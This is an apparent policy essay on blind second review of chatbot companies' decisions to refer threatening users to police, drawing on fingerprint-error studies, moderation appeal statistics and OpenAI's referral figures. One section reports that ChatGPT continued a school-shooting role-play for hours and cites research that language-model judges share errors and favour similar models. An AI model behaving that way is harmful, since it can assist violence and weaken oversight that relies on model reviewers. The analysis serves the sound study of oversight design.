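In another part of the study, examiners saw two earlier conclusions before giving a third. They confirmed 73.0 percent of correct matches, compared with 94.2 percent in the ordinary check, although one would expect seeing earlier conclusions to make them agree more often. They rejected 96.5 percent of wrong matches, compared with 100 percent in the ordinary check. The researchers used different prints for the two conditions, so harder prints could explain both differences. Examiners who knew they were in an experiment may also have suspected a trick. The study is therefore poor evidence of how much knowing an earlier verdict makes people more likely to agree with it.

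On balance, an AI company should hide the first verdict from the second reviewer where it can, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. Context can clearly sway experts, and withholding a conclusion for an hour or two does little harm if the reviewer can see it afterwards.

### How often two examiners make the same mistake

Blind review helps only if the second reviewer doesn't make the same mistake as the first. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) measured how often examiners independently made the same mistakes. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs, and the examiners did not see each other's answers. In 520 of the 744 pairs, both prints came from the same finger.

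Examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different sources, or about 0.1 percent, and no two examiners made the same one. The researchers concluded that a blind second examiner would have caught all six.

Wrong exclusions, in which an examiner says that two prints from the same finger have different sources, were much more common. The rate was 7.5 percent, and 85 percent of examiners made at least one. These errors also clustered on particular pairs. If every pair had been equally hard, two examiners would both have wrongly excluded about 0.3 percent of all same-finger pairs, a total that includes pairs with a print the examiner judged too poor to compare. The actual estimate was 0.85 percent, nearly three times as high.

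For one badly distorted pair of fingerprints, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly said that the prints came from different fingers, and none identified the match. A third or fifth opinion on that pair would usually have made the wrong answer look more certain.

Ulery and colleagues estimate that a blind second examiner would catch 81 percent of wrong exclusions. In the 2012 retest, examiners who unknowingly saw their own cases again seven months later caught 69.9 percent. A new examiner did only somewhat better, which suggests that many of the errors were lapses or borderline calls rather than fixed beliefs. A small company with only one threat specialist could get some benefit by having her re-read old cases without telling her what she decided, though this would not work for urgent cases.

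Later studies have found a similar imbalance between the two kinds of error. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* reports a test of 226 examiners on palm prints, in which the false match rate was 0.7 percent and the wrong exclusion rate was 9.5 percent. Examiners seem to set their thresholds to avoid accusing the wrong person, even if they miss more matches. A company that refers users only for "imminent and credible" threats has made a similar choice, so both of its reviewers may be especially likely to miss the same people.

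A newer American study tested 156 fingerprint examiners on 100 pairs each in 2022. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, note that the participants' responses are publicly available, so outsiders can check how often two examiners make the same error. An AI company could run such a test internally on invented conversations, though it would have to decide what the right answers were.

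### What goes in the case file

The FBI changed its procedures after the Mayfield error, and some of the changes would apply to chat moderation. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), a supervisor now picks the blind verifier from a different team, partly because that person is less likely to have overheard discussion of the case. The verifier gets unmarked photographs instead of images from the database search, which would reveal that a computer had already suggested a match. The FBI also sends some exclusions and inconclusive results for blind verification, so that receiving a package doesn't reveal the original conclusion. Examiners told the inspector general that they couldn't guess what the first examiner had concluded.

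The FBI does this only for cases with the highest risk of error, such as those that depend on a single print. It had tried making decoy packages for verifiers, but found this took too much time.

A chatbot company can accidentally reveal the first verdict in several ways, most obviously through its selection of cases. If the second team receives only cases that the first team decided not to refer, it knows what the first team decided. The company should therefore mix referred and unreferred cases, including some undisputed ones. The account's status is another clue, because a ban shows that someone took the user seriously, and a ban without a police report reveals nearly the whole decision. The company could hide the status, along with the risk score from the software that flagged the conversation.

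The file should contain the following material before the second reviewer gives an answer:

- The complete conversations, with dates and the chatbot's replies. Excerpts are risky because the first reviewer chose them to support a conclusion.
- The account's history, including earlier flags and any linked accounts. Whoever prepares the file removes earlier reviewers' opinions but leaves the messages that caused the flags.
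- Facts the first team gathered, such as a translation, the source of a quotation, or evidence that a supposed target is a character in a game.

Facts and opinions are not always easy to separate. The second reviewer can check a statement like "The user quotes a novel", but "The user is writing a novel" could be the first reviewer's conclusion, and accepting it would decide the case.

Reading everything also takes time. The daily average that OpenAI's lawyers gave for Van Rootselaar implies roughly 5,000 messages from January to the middle of June 2025. At five seconds a message, a reviewer would need about seven hours to read them, not counting ChatGPT's replies. The second reviewer will have to search and sample long histories. She should choose the search terms herself, since the first reviewer's terms would lead her back to the passages he found.

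She would then work in two stages. In the first, she marks the messages she considers important and records an answer, a confidence score and brief reasons. The software then locks this record and shows her the first team's notes. In the second stage, she may change her answer, but the company keeps both versions. The FBI has a comparable rule for individual examiners, who must document a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's. If they notice something new during the comparison, they mark it on a separate photograph.

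This addresses the best objection to blind review, that it wastes what the first team learned. Suppose the second reviewer wants to refer the dismissed man who asked about office car parks and rifles. The notes then show that he works as a parking contractor and has discussed deer hunting for months. She can change her mind, and an auditor can later see that she did so because of these facts and not a colleague's disagreement.

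### Combining two answers

In this invented example, a company flags 1,000 cases, 20 of which involve dangerous users. Each reviewer recognises 70 percent of the dangerous users and wrongly wants to refer 5 percent of the 980 harmless users. The reviewers' errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake on a case doesn't make another's more likely. The table shows the average results under four decision rules.

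| Decision rule | Dangerous users referred | Missed threats | Mistaken referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 14 | 6 | 49 |
| Either of two may refer | 18.2 | 1.8 | 95.6 |
| Both must agree to refer | 9.8 | 10.2 | 2.5 |
| A third reviewer settles splits | 15.7 | 4.3 | 7.1 |

If each reviewer independently misses 30 percent of dangerous users and either can refer a user alone, the company misses only the 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) that both reviewers miss. But harmless users are more likely to be referred by mistake, because either reviewer can make that error. If both reviewers must agree, the company avoids almost all mistaken referrals but misses about half of the dangerous users, compared with 30 percent when there is only one reviewer.

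Using a third reviewer to settle splits beats the single reviewer on both counts. The third reviewer reads only the roughly 102 cases on which the first two disagree, about 8 of which involve dangerous users. Breast clinics use arbitration in essentially the same way. The figures are a bit optimistic because they assume that the third reviewer is as accurate on disputed cases as on others, and disputed cases are presumably harder.

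The best rule depends on how bad each error is. If a referral always prevents an attack, letting either reviewer refer is better than using a third reviewer only when a missed threat is more than about 35 times as bad as a mistaken referral. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad would therefore let either reviewer refer and accept the 96 mistaken referrals, while someone who thinks it is nine times as bad would use a third reviewer. Requiring both reviewers to agree makes sense only if a needless police visit is worse than a missed attack, and few people would say it is.

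A company could also use different rules for different actions. One reviewer's vote could be enough to keep watching an account or to consult a psychologist, while calling the police would need two votes out of three. Wrongly watching someone does less damage than wrongly calling the police, and is easier to reverse.

### When reviewers share their mistakes

Real reviewers' errors are not independent. They may have had the same training, or the user may hide his intentions well enough to fool anyone. If each reviewer misses a dangerous user with probability *q*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss is

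*q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the result for independent reviewers, and the second is the extra risk from shared errors, which disappears at *r* = 0. At *r* = 1 the two reviewers always miss the same people, so the probability is *q* and the second reviewer adds nothing.

With *q* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5 percent of the dangerous users instead of 9 percent. If either reviewer can refer a user, together they find 16.1 of the 20, down from 18.2. The same formula works for mistaken referrals, with *q* = 0.05. The next table assumes the same correlation for both kinds of error.

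| Correlation | Either may refer: dangerous users | Either may refer: mistaken | Both must agree: dangerous users | Both must agree: mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2 | 95.6 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 17.8 | 90.9 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 16.1 | 72.3 | 11.9 | 25.7 |
| 1 | 14 | 49 | 14 | 49 |

Shared errors do the most damage when both reviewers must agree to a referral, which seems to be the safest rule for harmless users. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.5 between the reviewers' errors raises mistaken referrals from 2.5 to almost 26. A company that tells the public "two people approved every referral" may be offering much less protection than the claim implies.

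The formula also shows the benefit of blind review. If the second reviewer knows the first answer, copies it in half of the cases and judges the rest independently, the correlation is 0.5. If she copies it in a tenth of the cases, the correlation is 0.1.

A second reviewer may follow the first reviewer's answer for a sound reason rather than out of laziness. In the example, 2 percent of flagged users are dangerous, but the rate falls to 6 in 937, or about 0.6 percent, among those the first reviewer declined to refer. If the second reviewer knows he declined to refer a user, it makes sense for her to start from the lower figure, and doing so could make her own answer more accurate. But if the company then counts her answer as a separate vote, it counts part of his judgment twice. It is better to collect independent answers and let the decision rule combine them.

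For fingerprints, the figures from Ulery and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.11 for wrong exclusions among examiners who work blind. The correlation for chat reviewers is unknown but probably higher, because the examiners came from many organisations, while a company's reviewers would apply the same threshold after the same training. Hiding the reviewers' answers from each other would not remove errors that come from a shared threshold.

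### Language models as second reviewers

A language model can read a long chat history in minutes and has no colleagues it might embarrass by disagreeing. It is also easy to keep blind, because it receives only what the company puts in the prompt. Meta is the most prominent company to use language models for second opinions in moderation. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (January 2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had started using large language models to give a second opinion on some content before it took enforcement action.

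Like cross-check, this covered only decisions to act. That May, in its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said language models were outperforming human reviewers in some policy areas. It was also using them to take posts out of the human review queue when they were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. For a chatbot company, that second use would be dangerous without regular human checks, because a threat the models missed could leave the queue before anyone read it.

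Meta also reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half from the previous quarter. It is hard to tell how much of this drop was due to the models, because Meta had loosened several rules in January and stopped looking proactively for less serious violations. Both changes lead to fewer removals, and therefore fewer wrongful ones.

Research from 2025 suggests that when companies ask models from different developers for opinions, those opinions are less independent than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models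 had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved, and that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves.

The 60 percent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A decision about a referral has only one wrong answer, so the figure can't be used as *r* in the formula. The models in these studies are also old by now, and nobody tested them on threats. But the trend is a reason to doubt that newer models will be more independent of each other.

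If a chatbot company uses its own model to review its chatbot's conversations, the reviewer may repeat the chatbot's mistakes. In the reported Texas case, ChatGPT continued a role-play about a school shooting for hours, apparently because it treated the conversation as fiction. A closely related model reading the transcript later might treat it as fiction too. A model from another developer would be a better choice, but the company would then have to send private conversations to a competitor or run an open-weight model itself.

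For now, a language model is probably more promising as a trigger for human review than as a voter. It could check every case that the first team closed and send the second team those it classifies differently. This would catch some errors that all the human reviewers shared, because the model's errors should differ at least partly from theirs. Reviewers may still dismiss correct flags, as arbitrators did with some of the AI's correct warnings in the London breast screening study. The company could reduce this risk by having the second team read each case before learning that a model had flagged it.

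### Deadlines and what happens to the account

A disputed case needs a deadline based on how soon an attack might come. A company could allow one hour if someone thinks the user may act within a day, 24 hours if the user has a weapon and a target but no date, and five days for everything else, though these numbers are placeholders.

If a reviewer believes that someone will be hurt within hours, the company should call the police first and run the second review afterwards. If that review found, for instance, that the "target" was a fictional town, the company could still tell the officers. The company also needs a rule for missed deadlines. Meta applies the original decision when nobody has had time for a second look. Under that practice, a disputed case could be closed without a referral because reviewers were busy over a weekend. Passing the case to a named person on call would be safer.

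In the meantime the company must decide what to do with the account. Suspending it stops the chatbot from helping with an attack, but also alerts the user that somebody has noticed. The company then can't see what the user writes next unless it can detect any new account. OpenAI failed to detect Van Rootselaar's.

Leaving the account fully open allows more evidence to accumulate, but the chatbot might give a dangerous person useful advice while the reviewers argue. Leaving it open would also be hard to defend to a victim's family.

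A partial restriction looks like the best default. The chatbot would refuse anything about weapons, targets or explosives and offer a crisis line where appropriate, while the rest of the service kept working. The company would preserve the conversations, try to block new accounts, and alert the second team to new messages. An attentive user might still notice the change. If the user asked for practical help with an attack, the company would suspend him at once.

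Any temporary restriction should end automatically when the review does, unless someone decides to extend it. Otherwise a harmless user could stay locked out because nobody remembered the case. A more serious risk is that staff may feel a suspension has dealt with the danger and lose interest in the referral. The software should therefore keep the decision to suspend a user separate from the decision on whether to tell the police, so that a suspension never closes the referral.

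### Who may overrule the second team

The FBI settles disputes between examiners in a series of steps. The examiners first discuss the disagreement. If that fails, the head of the unit has each of them write a detailed analysis and study the other's. A third examiner then joins the discussion. After that, the case can go to the section chief and to a deputy assistant director, who can have a scientific board convened. An assistant director accepts or rejects the board's recommendations.

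The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General had wanted new examiners to take over disputed cases, because discussion could end with one examiner "talked into" agreeing. The FBI kept the discussions but now requires examiners to document every dispute, even one settled informally, and requires blind verification of any match that results from a dispute. The office reported that examiners said they now felt free to disagree and that managers did not treat a disagreement as an error. The interviews were with current employees, so some may have been reluctant to criticize their employer.

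A chatbot company dealing with a possible attack has no time for that many steps. The third reviewer could read the case without knowing who voted for what, then settle the split. The second team's result could stand unless one named executive overruled it.

In the invented example with independent errors, the company refers 15.7 dangerous users and makes 7.1 mistaken referrals under the rule with a third reviewer. If an executive who judges cases exactly as well as the reviewers also had to approve every referral, the company would refer only 11.0 dangerous users and make 0.4 mistaken referrals. It would miss almost five more dangerous users to avoid about seven mistaken referrals. This tradeoff would be even less attractive if the executive were worse at judging threats than the specialists or worried about publicity.

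A company may still have reason to let somebody overrule the second team, which could misread the law or start routinely referring everyone to protect itself. The company could reasonably give this power to one executive who doesn't work in communications, public policy or sales. The executive would have to read the case file and write down a reason before the deadline. If the executive missed the deadline, the second team's decision would take effect.

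The written reason should make clear whether the executive disagrees about the user or about the threshold. A new blind reader could check a judgment about the user, but the company should send a complaint about the threshold to whoever sets the rule.

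## How often a second review changes the decision

The change rate is the share of re-reviewed cases in which the second review changes the decision. No AI company appears to publish this rate for decisions about calling the police. The nearest figures come from appeals by banned users and disputes over social media posts, and they range from about 3 percent to more than 85 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in which cases reach a second reviewer and what counts as a reversal.

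### Ban appeals at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 10.6 percent of the number of appeals. The rate was much lower in two earlier periods, at 3.3 percent in the second half of 2025 (52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals) and 4.2 percent in the second half of 2024 (36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals; Anthropic, 2025).

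The success rate roughly tripled within half a year, while the number of appeals rose almost eightfold. Anthropic doesn't say why. A new detection system may have banned many people by mistake, or the company may have become more willing to restore accounts. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its Supported Region Policy, so some successful appeals may have come from users who only had to show which country they live in. Anthropic doesn't break down the 42,000 reversals by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many were related to violence.

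The published figures also don't show how many bans were wrong, because Anthropic received only about one appeal for every 29 bans. If everyone who was wrongly banned appealed and won, 42,000 bans were wrong, or 0.4 percent of the total. If bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, the number would be about 1.2 million.

OpenAI publishes less usable data on appeals. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives counts of government requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but not of ban appeals. Its 2025 report under the EU's Digital Services Act covers only users in the EU and puts the complaint figures in separate data files. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company also includes warnings to users under "suspension", so its suspension figures are not comparable with Anthropic's ban figures.

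An OpenAI user who objects to a ban can email the company or contact its support staff. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may reassess" the case based on any new information the user provides, and will reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI wrote in its EU report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals over terminated accounts. The report does not specify whether the agent must be someone other than the person who confirmed the violation, or whether the agent sees the earlier conclusion.

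An appeal also differs from the proposed second review because it usually includes an explanation from the user. For example, a novelist can send the manuscript her violent questions were for. If OpenAI then restores her account, the first reviewer's decision may still have been reasonable given the evidence at the time. A second team reviewing a possible attacker would normally have no such explanation.

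### Appeals under European law

The Digital Services Act gives people in the EU two ways to challenge a platform's decision without going to court. Article 20 requires online platforms to run a free complaints system. Users can complain for at least six months after a platform removes or hides their content, stops them earning money from it, or suspends their account. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it good enough reason to, and it can't leave complaints entirely to software. But the platform reviews its own decision, and Article 20 does not require a reviewer who is new to the case.

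Article 21 lets users go to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The platform pays the fees, and the user pays little or nothing. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine such bodies in eight member states. Their rulings don't bind the platforms, which only have to engage with them in good faith. (The authors work for one of the bodies, User Rights, and for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's success.)

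It is unclear how much either article helps users banned by a chatbot company. Both apply to online platforms, which the Act defines as hosting services that spread users' information to the public, and a private chat does not clearly fit that definition. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act. OpenAI includes ChatGPT in its report and says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but does not list them.

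Large platforms often reverse their moderation decisions on appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports reversals in 30 percent of 165 million internal appeals. Maynard's personal blog post, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, combines the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds reversals in 39.1 percent of 45.3 million complaints, counting partial reversals. That rate excludes Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. Rates for single services ranged from 9.6 percent at YouTube to 93.5 percent at the clothing retailer SHEIN.

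These figures are self-reported, and the complaint systems behind them have done poorly in audits. The consultancy KPMG found that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions in the 2024/2025 audits under the Act, with Article 20 among the worst.

The most detailed report from an outside body is Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. The centre started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre examined the content in 2,907 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them.

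| Route to second review | Source | Period | Cases | Changed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban appeals at Anthropic | Anthropic | Jan–Jun 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |
| Ban appeals at Anthropic | Anthropic | Jul–Dec 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| Complaints to the platform (Article 20) | European Commission | Two years to Feb 2026 | 165 million | Almost 50 million | 30% |
| Complaints to the platform (Article 20) | Maynard | Jul–Dec 2025 | 45.3 million | 17.7 million | 39.1% |
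| All outside bodies (Article 21) | Maynard | Jul–Dec 2025 | 7,770 | 6,641 | 85.5% |
| One outside body, content examined | Appeals Centre Europe | Apr 2025–Mar 2026 | 2,907 | 1,714 | 59% |

### Why the rates differ so much

People who think a platform has wronged them are more likely to appeal than people who know they broke the rules. Suppose a company bans 1,000 users and 50 of those bans are wrong. If 60 percent of the wrongly banned users appeal and only 3 percent of the others do, the company gets about 58 appeals and should grant 30 of them, a change rate of 51 percent. Now suppose it adds an appeal button, and 80 percent of the wrongly banned users and 40 percent of the others press it. It should then grant 40 of 420 appeals, or under 10 percent, even though 5 percent of its bans were wrong in both cases.

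In the half-year that Maynard covers, YouTube suspended people about 1.5 million times for repeatedly filing baseless complaints, which suggests that many of its appeals were hopeless. That may partly explain its low rate, or YouTube may simply be strict.

Organised groups also affect the mix of cases. Of the disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe examined content that platforms had left up, two thirds were about hate speech, and campaigning organisations had submitted many of those hate speech disputes. The centre overturned the platform in 63 percent of all the left-up cases, but in only about 48 percent of those that were not about hate speech. A few motivated organisations can therefore shift the overall rate substantially, even if all their complaints are justified.

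Meta's Oversight Board chooses its own cases from a very large number of appeals, looking for difficult or important ones. It has no reason to spend months on a post that Meta obviously handled correctly. Meta also looks again at cases the Board is considering, and sometimes concedes a mistake before the Board rules. The Board would therefore probably reverse a high share of the decisions it reviews even if Meta were right nearly all the time.

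Some "reversals" involve no review. When a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide in the user's favour by default. It did so 7,378 times, which is 72 percent of its decisions. Adding these to the 1,714 reversals that followed a review would raise its reversal rate from 59 to 88 percent.

Defaults probably explain much of the 85.5 percent in Maynard's tally. He suggests that the cases reaching outside bodies may be stronger, or that platforms may be too lenient with themselves in the first round. Both could be true, but he doesn't mention defaults. For the first half of 2025, the European Commission reported that outside bodies had overturned only 52 percent of closed cases on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and moderation seems unlikely to have become so much worse within six months. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes over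 suspended accounts that June. These disputes soon became its biggest category, and platforms supplied the relevant content in very few of them.

Eder and colleagues report that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1 percent of those with a substantive legal review. In more than a third of its completed cases, the platform had corrected itself early, after seeing the user's explanation. Those corrections count as changed decisions, but the platform made them itself, and it may have done so because giving in took less effort than arguing.

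The approval rate also depends on whether duplicate appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals, rejected 3,935 and set aside 865 as duplicates. Its approval rate was 42 percent with the duplicates included and 47 percent without them.

Some second reviews are effectively first reviews. The Slovak organisation digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe hate speech that, in the great majority of cases, had got past automated filters or had never been assessed by the platform. The centre overturned 84 percent of those decisions. This is decent evidence that platforms moderate Slovak content badly, but poor evidence about what happens when one trained person re-reads another's work, as at an AI company after its investigators have spent days on an account.

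A platform doesn't always change its decision after a ruling against it. Close to 90 percent of User Rights cases involving TikTok ended with the content handled as User Rights recommended, compared with about 13 percent of those involving Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. A strict change rate, which includes only second reviews that lead to a different decision, would exclude most of those reversals.

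### The missing appeals against silence

Nearly all of these figures concern posts or accounts, but a few come somewhat closer to the question of who is dangerous. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 138 of 183 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported under rules on violence and crime, and with 12 of the 20 removals under such rules that it examined. The first figure is the better analogy for a missed threat because it concerns failures to act.

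But the centre was asking whether a post broke a platform's rules, which someone can usually settle by reading the post and the rules. In one case it agreed with TikTok's decision to suspend a Dutch user for praising somebody who threw a brick into a flat. An AI company deciding on a referral has to predict whether the user will commit such an act, which the centre did not have to do.

People can complain about a reported post, but nobody outside the company can appeal a decision not to call the police. Appeals therefore produce a lot of data on whether companies punish too many users, but almost none on whether they should have warned somebody. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 35 percent of the fewer than 150 suspensions it could review, but those reversals don't show whether anyone should have called the police.

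Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that first decisions are nearly always right. Platforms have no obvious motive to reverse tens of millions of sound decisions. Even if a large share of the reversals were concessions or clerical corrections, many real mistakes would remain. The figures don't show whether specialists at an AI company err as often as a social network's filters.

### OpenAI's referrals to the police

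OpenAI's referral figures are more relevant, but very limited. Mint, citing *The Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources, reported that the company used to make about 15 to 30 referrals a year. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced more than 200 in the third quarter alone, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). At that pace it would make over 800 a year, more than 26 times the top of the earlier range.

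OpenAI probably now catches cases it would once have closed, but no public evidence links the increase to a second review. The company had made its referral criteria more flexible and promised to check the thresholds at which its software flags violence. ChatGPT's use has presumably grown, and any reviewer would think harder about closing a file after Tumbler Ridge.

Ordinary changes like these multiply. If twice as many people had violent conversations, the software flagged three times as large a share of them, and reviewers referred five times as large a share of what they saw, referrals would rise thirtyfold without anybody reading a case twice. (These multipliers are invented. OpenAI has published none of the real ones.)

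The two numbers may not count the same thing. The old one comes from people familiar with the company, and the new one from the company itself. OpenAI has not said whether a report to two agencies about one user counts once or twice. It also gives no total for any earlier quarter, and no breakdown by country, by type of threat or by what the police did next. Its transparency page does give an exact count of emergency requests from governments (28 in the first half of 2026), but these aren't referrals, because the authorities approached OpenAI.

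OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and it links to news stories about a cyberstalking case in Florida and a farmer in Brazil. Police accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

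That puts his arrest at around 20 June, so this referral came before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on. The case may still be an example of a referral that saved a child. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, the Brazilian authorities would have found it harder to judge whether the man was planning something or playing along with a story.

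Even a perfect breakdown of the 200 would not show how often a second review changes the decision. A second review can turn a "no" into a referral, but it can also stop a referral that the first team wanted to make, so a company with an excellent second team might make fewer referrals than before. To measure the second team's effect, outsiders would need to know how many cases it re-read and how many decisions it changed in each direction.

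### The planned Community Safety Report

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, which could include figures on how often a second review changes the decision. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The reports are supposed to explain how OpenAI detects, investigates and responds to violence and other safety problems, and to include anonymised examples and "relevant data".

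Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to any particular metric. It has not promised referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans, let alone anything about disagreements between reviewers. The anonymised examples could be useful, particularly if they included a case OpenAI got wrong, but a company choosing its own examples has an obvious reason to leave out its mistakes.

The first edition will also be hard to compare with later ones, because OpenAI announced new safeguards midway through the period. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end the most serious conversations automatically and that repeated incidents may lead to a temporary suspension. If a chat ends after ten messages instead of two hundred, reviewers will have less evidence to judge. Referrals might then fall because the product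 stopped people from describing their plans, even if just as many people have them.

### The promised re-review of old cases

Solomon announced a re-review of old flagged cases in March 2026, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm it to BetaKit, and no result is known. Neither OpenAI's transparency page nor Rijo's account of the October announcement gives a number of reopened cases or mentions a referral that came from one. The company may have completed the re-review without announcing it, done part of it, or not started. If it reopened old cases over the summer, some of the 200 referrals could have come from them, which would be another reason for the jump.

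Reopening past cases would be the most direct test of a second review proposed so far, because it would use real conversations and the actual decision on whether to call the police. It would also include people whom no one had reported or complained about. Even a simple count, such as "we reopened 400 cases and referred 12," would be better evidence than anything now available.

It would not be a clean test, though, because OpenAI also changed the rule, so a case could come out differently even if the first reviewer made no error. A better test would give each old case to two new reviewers who know neither the original decision nor each other's answers. One would apply the criteria in force at the time, and the other would apply the new ones. If, out of 400 cases OpenAI had declined to refer, reviewers referred 8 under the old criteria and 60 under the new ones, the 8 would be an estimate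 of how often a second review changes the decision, and the other 52 would be mostly the effect of the new rule.

Hindsight would still be a problem, because anyone who re-read these conversations after February 2026 would know what had happened in Tumbler Ridge and what the newspapers had written about the people who decided against a referral. They might then refer almost any conversation that mentioned a gun. OpenAI could check for this by mixing in old conversations that everyone had considered harmless and counting how many the reviewers now wanted to refer.

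### A study that would settle the question

To find out what a second review does, a company would have to give it to some contested cases and not to others, and choose between them at random. If managers picked the cases, they would send the most worrying ones, and the second team would seem to change a lot of decisions because it got harder cases. A trial could work as follows:

1. The first team records its decision. If the case meets a deliberation trigger, for instance because two reviewers disagreed, it enters the trial. If anyone thinks an attack could come within days, the case stays out and gets a second review immediately.
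2. Software assigns the case at random to one of three groups. In the first, the original decision stands. In the second, a colleague on the same team re-reads the case and knows what the first reviewers decided. In the third, a separate team reads it blind.
3. The first reviewers don't learn which group a case is in, so they can't put more effort into the files that somebody else will check.
4. The company records whether the decision changed and in which direction.
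5. Researchers outside the company, who don't know the groups either, collect what happened over the next two years. They would look for violence, charges and weapons that police found, and also for visits to people who turned out to be harmless.
6. They count every case in the group to which the software assigned it, even if the second team missed its deadline.

The middle group is included because any second review might help, even one that isn't independent. If a colleague at the next desk changes 14 percent of decisions and a separate blind team changes 15 percent, the company doesn't need to set up the separate team.

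A second review can change a decision without improving it. Two competent people will often disagree about a borderline case, and a second team that decided at random would also change many decisions. To test the second team, the company could slip in some invented conversations for which outside threat assessors had agreed on the right answer beforehand. A good team would overturn most of the wrong decisions on these and leave the right ones alone. Invented conversations are never quite like real ones, but they would at least reveal a team that was deciding at random.

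Later outcomes are the better test, and random assignment avoids much of the selective-labels problem because the three groups would, on average, start with the same proportion of dangerous users. If clearly fewer people in the third group went on to hurt someone, the blind review would be the likely reason, even though nobody could identify which attack it had prevented.

Very few users attack anybody, so measuring whether a second review prevents violence would take many cases. Suppose 1 percent of contested cases would end in serious violence within two years, which is probably too high, and a blind review would halve that. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study comparing two groups would need about 4,700 cases in each. A study with three groups would need about 14,000 in total, which a company with 1,000 contested cases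 a year would take 14 years to collect. Several companies could pool their cases, but they would have to agree on what counts as a contested case.

Measuring how often a second review changes the decision takes far fewer cases than measuring whether it saves lives, which the trial could establish only much later, if ever. If the true rate of change is around 10 percent, about 400 blind reviews would be enough to estimate it to within 3 percentage points. To tell a 15 percent rate in the blind group from 8 percent in the same-team group, researchers would need about 320 cases in each. A large company might collect that many in a year or two, so the trial could show fairly soon whether a separate team changes decisions.

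Following users for two years would be difficult because many accounts carry no real name, and police records are scattered across countries that won't share them with a technology company or its researchers. If investigators worked harder to identify people in the third group because they wanted to refer them, they would also find more of the later violence in that group. The researchers would therefore have to make the same effort to identify people in all three groups, including users whom the company had decided to leave alone. Some of those users would reasonably object.

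The strongest objection is ethical. Someone in the first group could kill people after his case had raised doubts but been randomly assigned no second review, and the company would find that hard to defend to a jury. But the first group would get what contested cases apparently get now, and the most urgent cases would be outside the trial. A new second team would also be too small at first to read everything, so the company would have to ration its time, and a lottery is at least as fair as giving priority to whoever pushes hardest. If the objection still seemed decisive, the company could drop the first group and compare only the two kinds of second review. Every case would then get another look, and the trial could still show whether separation and blindness add anything.

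## The costs of a second review: mistaken referrals, lost privacy and delay

A second review can send police to more harmless people, expose private conversations to more readers and delay a correct warning. It also requires more staff to read about violence. The extent of these harms depends partly on what the company lets the second team change, because a team that can stop a referral may prevent some of them.

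### What a police visit can do

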